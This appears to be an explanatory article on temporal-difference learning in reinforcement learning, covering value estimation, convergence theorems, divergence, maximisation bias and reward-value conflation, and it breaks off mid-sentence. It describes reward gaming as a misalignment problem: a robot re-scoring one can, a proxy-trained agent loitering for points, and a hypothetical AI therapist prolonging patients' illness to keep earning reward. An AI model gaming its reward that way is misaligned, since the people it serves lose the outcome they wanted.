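# Temporal-difference learning and the gap between learned values and final outcomes

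## Rewards, values and how temporal-difference learning links them

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods that use the earlier part of a sequence of events to predict the later part. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most numerical reward. The agent usually predicts how much reward lies ahead. A TD method corrects each prediction by comparing it with the prediction one step later, and compares only the last prediction directly with the actual result. This often makes learning faster and reduces the computation it requires. It also means that the agent can learn to predict high reward from something that merely precedes reward, and can keep doing so for a time after the reward stops following. Psychologists and neuroscientists see a similar pattern in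 animals that respond to a light or a bell after it has repeatedly preceded food.

### States, rewards and returns

An agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it has a state, which is the information available to it about its situation, and it chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. If the policy involves chance, it gives a probability for each action in each state.

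Many tasks consist of episodes with a definite end, such as games or trips through a maze. The designers of a chess program might give it a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end. A reward that comes only at the end of an episode is called a terminal reward. Language models trained on mathematics problems often receive a terminal reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

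The agent's task is to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it comes after Rₜ₊₁. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds about 0.39 to the return. With γ = 1, rewards are not discounted, which works as long as every episode ends.

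The true value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent goes on acting by its present policy:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The same position can therefore have a high value for a strong player and a low one for a beginner. An action value, q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The agent usually does not have access to either quantity, so it learns an estimate, V(s), of the state value v(s). The value error is the difference V(s) − v(s).

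Reward and value often differ, and this is not an error. A chess position one move before checkmate brings a reward of 0 but has a value close to 1 for the player about to win. Values predict future rewards, and an agent that looked only at immediate rewards could not tell this position from a hopeless one. People often confuse the two, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists "confusing reward with value" first among practical pitfalls. A value estimate is accurate if it matches the average return that follows.

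### Learning from the outcome and learning from the next estimate

The most direct way to learn a value is to wait until the episode ends, add up the rewards, and move the estimate some way towards the total. This is the Monte Carlo update:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(Sₜ)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. With α = 0.5 it covers half the distance.

TD learning rests on a simple fact about returns: the return from now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. True values must satisfy the same relation on average, and this condition is the Bellman equation. The agent does not yet know the return from the next state, but it has an estimate of it, and the simplest TD method, TD(0), puts that estimate in its place:

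V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The quantity in square brackets is the TD error, written δₜ. Training an estimate on a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the Monte Carlo and TD(0) rules with a drive home, in which the driver predicts minutes instead of reward. When he leaves the highway, he expects to need 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later he is stuck behind a truck and expects to need another 10. The drive from the highway exit to his house takes 23 minutes. The Monte Carlo error for the exit is 8 minutes, so with α = 0.5 the estimate rises by 4, but only once he is home. The TD(0) target is 20 minutes, the 10 already gone plus the 10 still expected. The error is 5 minutes, so the estimate can rise by 2.5 while he is still behind the truck.

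*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) presented the first formal theory of temporal-difference methods, including a proof of convergence for a restricted class of problems. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program had already used the idea, adjusting its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next.

A learned estimate can be a better training target than the actual outcome, as Sutton showed with the example of a game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to defeat 90% of the time. One day she reaches a position she has never seen, moves from it into the bad position, and happens to win. A Monte Carlo update moves the new position's value toward a win. TD(0) moves it toward the bad position's 10% chance of winning, which is the better estimate because the win came from luck after she had left the new position.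 Sutton also pointed out that the reverse can happen. Suppose the bad position always leads to victory when it follows the new one, and usually to defeat otherwise. TD(0) then uses an average that doesn't apply to the new position, while the Monte Carlo update uses the correct value. Bootstrapping is safest when the next state has the Markov property, meaning that it contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

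Between the two rules lies a continuous range, which Sutton called TD(λ). The link is an identity. If the estimates stay fixed during an episode, the Monte Carlo error is the sum of all the TD errors from that point on:

Gₜ − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

TD(λ) multiplies the TD error k steps ahead by an extra factor λᵏ. Setting λ = 0 keeps only the first term, which gives TD(0), and setting λ = 1 leaves all the terms unchanged, which gives the Monte Carlo update. Values in between mix bootstrapped targets with observed returns.

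Sutton compared settings of λ on a random walk over five states in a row. Each walk began in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until it left the row at one end, and the learner had to predict the chance of leaving on the right. He used 100 training sets of ten walks each. When he presented each set repeatedly until the predictions settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest error. When he presented each set only once, the best λ was near 0.3. In both experiments, λ = 1 did worst. λ = 0 lost its lead in the second experiment partly because TD(0) passes information back along a sequence by only one step per presentation.

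### A worked example

That slowness is easy to see in a chain of three cues. Cue A comes first, then B, then C. After C, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. The agent makes no choices. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and all estimates start at 0.

In the first episode, the TD(0) updates leave the estimates for A and B at 0, because the estimate for the cue after each is still 0. The reward directly follows C, so C's estimate rises to 0.5. In the second episode, B's estimate moves halfway towards C's 0.5 and reaches 0.25, while C's rises to 0.75. A's estimate first changes in the third episode, when it moves halfway towards B's 0.25. The estimates are then 0.125 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.875 for C. Under Monte Carlo updates, all three estimates would be 0.875, because the same return of 1 followed each cue three times.

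From the fourth episode on, the reward is gone.

| Episode | Reward | A, TD(0) | B, TD(0) | C, TD(0) | A, λ = 0.5 | A, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.4375 | 0.5313 | 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.2188 | 0.4609 | 0.2188 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5313 | 0.3906 | 0.1094 | 0.3555 | 0.1094 |
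| 7 | 0 | 0.4609 | 0.25 | 0.0547 | 0.2539 | 0.0547 |

When the reward stops, the TD(0) estimate for A is 0.125. It keeps rising for three unrewarded episodes, to 0.3125, 0.5 and 0.531, then starts to fall, and doesn't drop below 0.125 until the eighth. Under Monte Carlo updates, the estimate for A falls in the first unrewarded episode, from 0.875 to 0.4375.

The reason lies in the TD errors of episode 4, which are +0.375 on the step from A to B, +0.375 on the step from B to C, and −0.875 at the end, where C's estimate predicted a reward and none came. Their sum is −0.125, which is exactly the Monte Carlo error for A, a return of 0 minus an estimate of 0.125. TD(0) applies only the first error to A, and it is positive. The negative error at C takes two more episodes to affect A. A larger λ gives that error more weight in A's update within the same episode, but from these estimates, A would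 still rise in episode 4 for any λ below about 0.90.

The rise in A depends on when the reward stopped. If training had continued until all three estimates reached 1, A would have stayed at 1 for two unrewarded episodes and begun to fall in the third. The delay is more general than the rise, and it grows with the length of the chain. With ten cues, the first would not change until the tenth unrewarded episode.

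This does not make Monte Carlo the better method overall. If the reward came at random in half of the episodes, the Monte Carlo estimate for A would jump halfway towards 0 or 1 every time, whereas TD(0) would move A's estimate towards B's, which already averages over several past episodes. TD(0)'s estimates are steadier but take longer to reflect a change in reward. In this example the delay is temporary, since all the estimates return to 0 if the agent keeps meeting the cues and learning. If training stopped after episode 6, however, A's estimate would stay at 0.531.

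### Actor and critic

A common way to use value predictions to improve behaviour is to divide the agent into an actor, which holds the policy and chooses actions, and a critic, which produces the value estimates used to train the actor. After each action, the training procedure computes a TD error from the critic's estimates. It then makes that action more probable in that state if the error is positive and less probable if it is negative.

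The TD error stands in here for the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same state:

advantage(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

If the critic's estimates equal the true values, the TD error after action a equals the advantage on average, because the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state is q(s, a). Subtracting v(s) does not change the average direction in which the actor moves, but it removes a lot of noise. In a state where every action leads to a return of about 100, updates based on raw returns would make whichever action the agent took more likely, and it would take many trials to identify the better action.

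An error in the critic can pass to the actor. Suppose the agent in the worked example could have turned away at A but went on to B each time. In the first unrewarded episode, the TD error for that step is +0.375, so the actor becomes more likely to go on to B even though the episode ends without reward. An advantage estimate from the full return would be −0.125, which would make the actor less likely to go on to B. The λ mixture can be used here too, for the same reason.

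Other agents have no separate actor. In Q-learning, the agent learns action values and mostly takes the action with the highest value. Its target is the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the best action in the next state, even if the agent takes a different action there. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning that it learns about one policy from data that another policy may have gathered. TD(0), as described above, is on-policy because it learns about the policy that produced the data.

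Modern agents usually estimate values with a neural network, trained to make the squared TD error small, rather than keep a table with one entry per state. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, compared the usual TD error, target minus prediction, with the change that an update actually produces in the prediction, divided by the learning rate. In a table the two are identical. When the estimate is a weighted sum of features, the second equals the first times the squared length of the feature vector, so an update can be larger or smaller than the table rule specifies. On a pendulum-balancing task and the Atari game Breakout, the two errors differed more with larger, more nonlinear networks and became closer again as learning settled. The effect of shared weights matters more for what follows. An update for one state also shifts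 the estimates for other states that share its features, including states that the agent has never visited.

### Three gaps between a value and the intended outcome

Suppose a robot's job is to clear empty cans from a building. It keeps driving to the kitchen, and its critic assigns the kitchen a high value, but the building stays full of cans. Three different faults could produce this behaviour.

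The estimate may be wrong in the situations where the robot trains. For example, people may have stopped leaving cans in the kitchen, but the robot has not yet lowered its estimate for the corridor that leads there. This is value error in training, and cue A at 0.531 is a pure example of it. Besides delay, the error can come from too little data, a network that cannot represent the true values, or a state that leaves out something important, as in Sutton's reversed game.

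It can also arise when estimates agree with one another but no longer reflect the outcome. Samuel's checkers program came close to this. It moved the evaluation of each position towards the next one, but never tied the last position of a game to a win or a loss. An evaluation that gives every position the same number satisfies such a rule perfectly. Its Bellman error, as the difference between an estimate and its expected one-step target was later called, is zero at every position before the last, yet it is useless for choosing moves. As a safeguard, Samuel added a fixed term for the program's lead in pieces, though the adjustable terms could in principle cancel it. During long runs of self-play he saw the program get worse, and found that resetting its largest weight to zero made it improve again. Sutton suspected that the program had drifted into evaluations that changed little from move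 to move and had little to do with winning. The program still came to rival human masters, so a missing link to the outcome does not always ruin the result.

The kitchen's value might instead be perfectly accurate in training and wrong in a new place. Suppose the cans were in the kitchen in every training building but are in the meeting rooms in this one. More training in the old buildings would not reveal the problem, because the estimate matches the return there every time. The robot needs experience of kitchens without cans, which it will get if it keeps learning in the new building. The error is then an ordinary lag like the one in the table, but it will persist if learning ended when the robot left the factory.

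Finally, the learned values may predict reward accurately in both old and new buildings, while the reward fails to capture what the designer wants. Suppose the robot earns a point whenever a sensor registers a can falling into its bin, and the kitchen has a table from which it can knock the same can into the bin again and again. The critic predicts a high return, and the robot gets it. The designer has to change the reward, because there is no value error to correct and better value learning would only make the robot more efficient at scoring points with one can.

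## What mathematics guarantees about bootstrapped values

If the can-collecting robot keeps training in the same buildings, its value estimates should approach the true values. Mathematicians have shown that they do if the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state. If states share weights, as they must in any large problem, the outcome depends on which states the agent updates and how often. The results below all compare estimates with the expected return, so we cannot use them to tell whether the reward matches what the designer wants.

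### Estimates in a table

Suppose an agent uses TD(0) with a table, a fixed policy and γ = 0.99, and no estimate in the table is wrong by more than 10. The target for a state is a real reward, which is right on average, plus 0.99 times the next state's estimate, so the target is wrong by at most 9.9 on average. Once the agent has moved every estimate to its average target, the same reasoning gives a limit of 9.801, and repeating the step shrinks the limit toward zero. A rule that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor in this way is called a contraction.

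The agent has to keep visiting every state, because it updates a state's estimate only when it visits that state. The learning rate also has to fall over time, slowly enough that the estimates can still move any distance but fast enough that random differences between episodes average out. Formally, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With a constant learning rate and random rewards, the estimates would fluctuate around the true values forever.

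Q-learning with a table has a similar guarantee. Rojas and Lee note that, under certain assumptions, it converges to the action values of the best possible policy, even if another policy gathers the data. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the source of the data matters little here because each table entry changes only through its own updates. Visiting one state more often than another therefore does not alter where the estimates settle, provided that the targets fit the policy the agent is learning about.

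### Linear estimates from on-policy data

No table can hold every chess position or camera image. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has fewer adjustable weights than there are states. In the linear case, the estimate is a weighted sum of features, V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …, and TD(0) changes the weights as follows:

w ← w + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]x(Sₜ)

This update takes no account of the fact that new weights also move the target.

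In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that TD(λ) with linear estimates still converges with probability one if the data are on-policy. They assumed a fixed policy, a discount factor below 1, learning rates that fall as described above, and a single endless run of experience in which every state can be reached from every other. They also assumed that no feature is a weighted sum of the others, but noted that this only simplifies the proof. Their remaining technical conditions hold automatically if the number of states is finite.

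The estimates usually don't converge to the true values, because the formula may be unable to represent them. The theorem limits the damage:

error of TD(λ) ≤ [(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)] × smallest achievable error

The error here is the root-mean-square difference between estimated and true values, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. The smallest achievable error is the error with the best possible weights. A table can represent any set of values, so its smallest achievable error is 0 and the limit is exact.

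With γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 for TD(0) and 1 for λ = 1. These are worst cases. A footnote in the paper gives a tighter bound, which V. Papavassiliou pointed out, with a factor of (1 − λγ) / √[(1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2λγ)]. The tighter bound follows from the Pythagorean theorem, because the unavoidable part of the error is at right angles to the part that TD learning adds.

| λ (γ = 0.99) | Original factor | Tighter factor |
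|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A small example shows where the added error comes from. Half the episodes consist of a red light, then a tone, then a reward of 1. The other half consist of a green light, then the same tone, then no reward. The agent's features distinguish the two lights but are identical for the tone in both kinds of episode. The tone's estimate settles at 0.5, the best the features allow. Monte Carlo updates still give the correct values of 1 for the red light and 0 for the green light. TD(0) moves the estimates for both lights toward the tone's estimate, so both end at 0.5.

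The green light therefore keeps a value of 0.5 even though reward never follows it. Unlike the delay in the chain of three cues, this error does not fade with more experience. The root mean square error is 0.5 for TD(0) and about 0.35 for Monte Carlo, a ratio of 1.41. With λ = 0.9, the green light would settle at 0.05 and the red light at 0.95.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy concluded that higher values of λ are likely to give more accurate estimates in the end. They also cited experiments in which a λ below 1 made learning much faster, so the best setting depends partly on how much data the agent has.

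Their proof treats TD learning, on average, as two operations: computing a target for every state, and choosing the weights whose estimates come closest to those targets. Computing the targets shrinks the distance between any two sets of values to at most γ times its size, if each state counts in proportion to how often the policy visits it. Fitting the weights cannot increase this distance if the fit counts states the same way. When the agent updates states at other frequencies, the two operations use different measures of distance, and fitting can add more error than computing the targets removes.

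### A two-state example of divergence

In a simple example, a state X always leads to a state Y, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. Each estimate is a single weight, w, times a feature that is 1 for X and 2 for Y. The estimates are therefore w and 2w, and both are exactly right when w = 0.

Now suppose the agent updates only X. This can happen with off-policy data if, at Y, the agent always takes an action that the policy it is learning about would never take, so that the learning rule ignores what follows. The TD error at X is 2γw − w, and each update gives

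w ← [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w

If w starts at 10, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the estimates are 10 for X and 20 for Y, so the target for X is 19.8. The update raises w to 10.98, but this also raises Y's estimate to 21.96. The TD error grows from 9.8 to about 10.8, so the next update is larger. Each update multiplies w by 1.098. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times as large as at the start, although the agent has never received any reward. This growth occurs whenever γ is above 0.5 and w does not start at 0, and a smaller learning rate only slows it.

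Updates at Y can stop this. If the episode ends after Y, the TD error there is −2w, and the update multiplies w by 1 − 4α, or 0.6. An on-policy agent updates X and then Y in each episode, which multiplies w by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66. After ten episodes, w has fallen to about 1.5% of its starting value. The inflated estimate at Y shrinks because the agent keeps comparing it with what happens after Y.

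The share of updates that must occur at Y to prevent divergence depends on the rest of the process. With small learning rates, about one update in five is enough if the episode ends after Y. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses a process in which Y, the second of two states, leads back to itself forever, again with zero rewards and γ = 0.99. With the estimates w and 2w, each update at Y then lowers w only slightly, so more than 96% of the updates must occur there. An agent that follows the process easily meets this condition because it spends nearly all its time in Y. If an agent updates both states equally often, its estimates diverge.

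The best-known example of such divergence is older, dating from 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Leemon Baird constructed a star of six states in which the five outer states all lead to the central one under the policy being learned. When the learner updated all six states equally often, Q-learning's weights grew without limit.

A later version has six outer states, a central state and eight weights. Each outer state has an estimate of 2wᵢ + w₈, where wᵢ is its own weight, and the central state has an estimate of w₇ + 2w₈. Increasing w₈ therefore raises the central state's estimate twice as much as an outer state's. With the usual starting weights, updates from all six outer states increase w₈, and only updates from the central state decrease it. The true values are all 0, the features can represent them exactly, and there are more weights than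 states, so the divergence is not caused by the model being too small. It also occurs when the learner uses exact expected targets, so noise is not the cause either.

These examples combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad. In the example with X and Y, function approximation makes an update at X also raise the estimate for Y. Bootstrapping then turns that higher estimate into a higher target for X. Off-policy data let the agent repeat the update at X without updating Y.

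According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, any two of the three elements can be combined safely. The survey says that TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, succeeded where Baird's example diverged because it learned on-policy from its own games, although it also bootstrapped and used function approximation. The rule holds for linear estimates but not for all nonlinear ones. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear on-policy example that diverges, with three states, no rewards and a single weight that moves the three estimates along a spiral. They called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether the same could happen with neural networks.

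Deep Q-learning has all three parts of the triad. It estimates action values with a neural network, it bootstraps, and it learns from stored experience, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says may not match the agent's current policy. The counterexamples show that such an agent can diverge, but not how often it will.

### What the remedies change

The table compares remedies on the example with X and Y. In each case, w starts at 1, α = 0.1, γ = 0.99, and the episode ends after Y. The agent updates only X, except in the second row.

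| Method | What changes | w after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | Nothing | About 11,500 |
| TD(0) on X and Y in turn | No off-policy data | Less than 0.0001 |
| Monte Carlo | No bootstrapping | Less than 0.0001 |
| Residual gradient | The update accounts for the moving target | Less than 0.0001 |
| Target network copied every 100 updates | The target moves less often | 1.98 |
| Regularisation with η = 1 | A penalty on large weights | 0.82 |

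Learning on-policy is the simplest remedy, but it prevents the agent from reusing old data or learning about one policy while following another. Emphatic TD keeps the off-policy data and reweights the updates so that they resemble on-policy ones, but the weights vary so much that the method is hard to use in practice.

Monte Carlo targets remove bootstrapping, and a larger λ weakens it. In the example, w shrinks for any λ above about 0.495. Both make the targets noisier, and the agent must wait for later steps to compute them.

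Baird's residual gradient method keeps all three elements but changes the direction of the update. It reduces the squared TD error, accounting for how the weights affect the target as well as the prediction. It always converges, but not necessarily to the right values. Suppose state A leads with equal probability to B, which brings a reward of 1, or to C, which brings 0. The true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. Applied to single observed transitions, the method settles on 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, even when a table stores each state's value separately, because moving the values of B and C towards that of A reduces the total squared TD error.

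Gradient TD methods avoid this by reducing only the part of the Bellman error that the features can express. With linear estimates, they converge to the TD solution even when the data are off-policy.

That solution can itself have very large errors. *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* (Manek and Kolter, 2022) studies a process with three states whose true values are 1, 2.2 and 1.05. From every state, the process moves to the first state with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. Two features can represent the true values almost perfectly. Manek and Kolter gave the third state 44% of the updates and varied how the rest were split between the first two. As the second state's share of that remainder approached about 10.3% or 80.7%, the error of the TD solution grew without limit. A method that always finds the TD solution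 therefore avoids divergence during learning but can still produce large value errors.

Deep Q-learning commonly uses a target network, a lagged copy of the network that supplies the estimates for the targets. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) explain in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* that some agents overwrite the copy at fixed intervals, while others move it a small fraction of the way towards the current network at every step. In the two-state example, freezing the target stops the immediate feedback. Over 100 updates, w approaches the frozen target of 1.98 and then stops growing. When the copy is next overwritten, the target rises and w nearly doubles again. The divergence is slower than without a target network, but w still exceeds 900 after 1,000 updates. In less extreme problems, the delay can give other updates time to correct the estimates. Pleiss and colleagues stress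 that although an older copy makes learning more stable, it trains the agent on outdated estimates. Their method favours transitions for which the lagged and current targets agree.

Regularisation adds a penalty, with strength η, that pulls the weights towards 0. In the two-state example, it works if η exceeds 0.98, and it finds the correct answer because the true values happen to be 0. Manek and Kolter found that regularisation fixes three standard examples of divergence, then built new examples in which it fails. In one, no amount of regularisation makes the estimates better than guessing 0 for every state.

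A small amount of regularisation can make the values learned by off-policy TD far worse. With a single weight, TD's solution is w = b/a, where a and b depend on the data, and regularisation of strength η changes it to b/(a + η). In ordinary regression, a is never negative, so a larger η always shrinks w. With off-policy TD, a can be negative. If a = −0.05, raising η from 0 to 0.049 makes the denominator −0.001 and w fifty times as large. In Manek and Kolter's three-state process, with 5%, 5% and 90% of the updates on the three states, the error grows without limit as η approaches 0.0634.

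Manek and Kolter found related failures in two other settings. A method that learns the weights for emphatic TD learned accurate values without regularisation but became arbitrarily inaccurate at some settings of η, and penalising the value estimates as well did not fix the problem. They also trained 100 small neural networks on a nine-state process. With some update frequencies, the networks did worse than guessing 0, with or without regularisation. They still consider regularisation a reasonable method, but recommend testing settings of η that span several orders of magnitude.

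### Maximisation bias

Q-learning's estimates can also be wrong without diverging, because its target uses the highest estimated action value in the next state. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest one is likely to be an overestimate.

Suppose that ten actions all have a true value of 0 and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. The largest is positive unless all ten errors are negative, which happens once in 1,024 cases. The average maximum would be 0.56 with two actions and about 2.51 with 100. The bias therefore grows with the number of actions, and in proportion to the size of the errors.

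Bootstrapping passes this bias back to earlier states. If a state leads to the ten actions with no reward, its target is too high by 1.54γ on average. If the state before it also offers ten actions with fresh errors of the same size, the bias grows again. If this continues forever and the average bias of an action value is b, then b must satisfy b = γ(b + 1.54), which gives b = 1.54γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the bias is about 152, even though every true value is 0.

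This calculation is an extreme case because it assumes that the random errors never shrink. When values are stored in a table and the learning rate falls over time, the errors shrink and the bias disappears with them, so the calculation does not contradict the convergence of Q-learning. Errors can persist in an agent with a neural network and limited data, and later experiments in games measured the resulting overestimates.

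Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to evaluate it. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the average target in the example is 0, because the error that made an action look best does not affect its evaluation. If the actions' true values differ, the target can be too low, because the first set sometimes chooses a worse action.

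### Long chains

Even when estimates converge, they can take a long time to do so. In a chain of n cues like the earlier one, if all estimates start at 0 and a reward of 1 follows every time, TD(0)'s estimate for the first cue after m episodes is exactly the probability of getting at least n heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. For three cues, three episodes and α = 0.5, this probability is 1/8, which matches the 0.125 in the worked example.

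The first estimate therefore reaches 0.5 after about n/α episodes. With 100 cues and α = 0.5, this takes 199 episodes, and with α = 0.1 it takes about 1,000. The same formula describes the decline after the reward stops. If all 100 estimates have reached 1 and α = 0.5, the first estimate is still above 0.5 after 198 episodes without reward.

Methods that follow a true gradient face a steeper increase. Schnell, Guastoni and Thuerey (2025), in *Temporal Difference Learning*, analysed the sum of the squared TD errors on the same kind of chain. The correct solution is simple, since every value is 1, but the condition number grows with the square of the chain's length. The condition number is the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature of the quantity that the method minimises. When it is high, gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it makes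 very slow progress in the flattest.

The condition number is about 175 for ten states and about 16,400 for 100. With the best constant learning rate, gradient descent needs about 200 steps to reduce the slowest-shrinking part of the error tenfold in the shorter chain, and about 19,000 steps, almost 100 times as many, in the longer one.

Schnell and colleagues used this to explain why TD remains popular although it can diverge. TD's updates don't account for how the target moves as the weights change, so they do not follow the gradient of any fixed quantity. When TD converges, this omission can speed up learning in the slowest directions, especially when the condition number is high. The residual gradient method guarantees convergence but loses this advantage. Schnell and colleagues proposed a compromise that takes the direction of each weight's change from the gradient and its size from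 TD.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorem for linear estimates does not cover most modern agents, because their neural networks are not linear in the weights. In the introduction to *Learning to Play* (2026), whose preface is dated April 2020, Aske Plaat described a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning as future work. He attributed many of the field's best-known advances, including TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo, to experiment and engineering. These successes show that nonlinear agents can learn useful values, but they do not provide an error bound for new agents.

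The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, but an agent that improves its behaviour keeps changing its policy. Each change alters the true values and how often the agent visits each state. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy noted that their result applies again if the policy eventually settles. They also pointed to examples in which it never settles, and left open how the estimates behave then.

The error bound weights each state by how often the agent visits it, so a state that the agent never visits adds nothing to the error, however wrong its estimate. Rare states add little. If a state occurs once in a million steps and all other estimates are correct, a value error of 1,000 in that state produces a root mean square error of only 1.

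Shared features determine what that estimate will be. Suppose that in training a light and a tone always appear together and are always followed by a reward of 1. Each has its own feature, and both weights start at 0. TD learning always changes the two weights by the same amount, so each ends at 0.5 and their sum predicts the reward perfectly. If the tone later appears alone, its value is 0.5. The true value might be 1 if the reward depended on the tone, or 0 if it depended on the light. Weights of 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, would have fitted the training data equally well, and more training on the pair would not favour any of these solutions over the others.

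## What happens when a value estimate is used as a reward

An accurate value estimate can still cause trouble if a designer uses it as a reward. Suppose the can-collecting robot usually finds five cans in the kitchen, each worth a point, so its critic correctly gives the kitchen doorway a value of about 5. To speed up training, the designer starts giving the robot 5 points for every step it spends in the doorway. The robot can now get more points by standing there than by collecting cans. The estimate was accurate because the robot went on to collect the cans, but the robot now receives the 5 points whether or not it collects them.

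### Conflating reward and value

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this mistake conflating reward and value. They also describe it as treating an instrumental goal, which is worth reaching only for what it leads to, as a terminal goal, which is worth reaching for its own sake. ("Terminal" here has nothing to do with the end of an episode.)

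Their definition compares the true reward r with the proxy reward r̂ on which the agent trains. The proxy conflates reward and value if, for some positive number c and some number k,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

V* is the value function of the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1. The proxy is nine parts true reward to one part value when β = 0.1, and value alone when β = 1. The numbers c and k allow for a proxy on a different scale or with a constant added to every state. Neither changes which policy is best, because Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run. V*(s) therefore adds up how far the best policy's rewards exceed that average after it starts in s.

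### A three-state example

The main example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it has a small probability ε on each step of reaching the instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1. The agent can then stay there or move to the terminal goal, which gives a reward of M. From the goal, it always returns to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one at the goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, and this average of about 0.19 a step is the best possible. An agent that stays in the instrumental state forever earns the worst possible average, −1 a step.

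Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it gives a reward of 1 instead of −1. An agent that keeps moving on gets a proxy reward of 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while one that stays in the instrumental state gets 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 on every step. The proxy reward for the goal is still 20 times the reward for the instrumental state, but the agent can collect the goal reward only once every 102 steps.

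Conflation with β = 0.1 produces almost exactly this proxy:

| State | True reward | V*, relative to the common state | Proxy with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The instrumental state has nearly the same value as the goal because an agent that reaches it has already finished the long wait. A tenth of that value is enough to outweigh the penalty for being there. With these numbers, any β above about 0.061 makes staying the best policy under the proxy. If M rises to 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.011, because the value of the instrumental state grows with M but the agent reaches the goal no more often.

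The paper's first theorem generalises this result. However small the degree of conflation, an agent that maximises the proxy earns a true reward of −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² (above 900 for β = 0.1), but the example shows that a much smaller M can be enough.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. Some states offer a high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and other states have a high value and are easy to revisit but give a reward well below the average. The first property matters a great deal in the example. If the agent could always leave the common state at once (ε = 1), a full cycle would take three steps. Even with a proxy equal to V*, the agent would then receive more per step from cycling (about 6.7) than from staying in the instrumental state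 (about 6.3).

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and a general version remains to be proved. Marklund and colleagues also warn that their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They still expect anticipated reward to influence learned rewards heavily. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder has a learned reward that is high whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so the therapist could get the most reward by prompting one-minute successes indefinitely.

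### Rewards learned from human choices

Few designers would deliberately pay a robot for standing in a doorway, but a reward function learned from people's choices can contain the same mistake. In a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. A program then looks for a reward function that explains the choices. It assumes that people compare only the rewards inside the clips, so that

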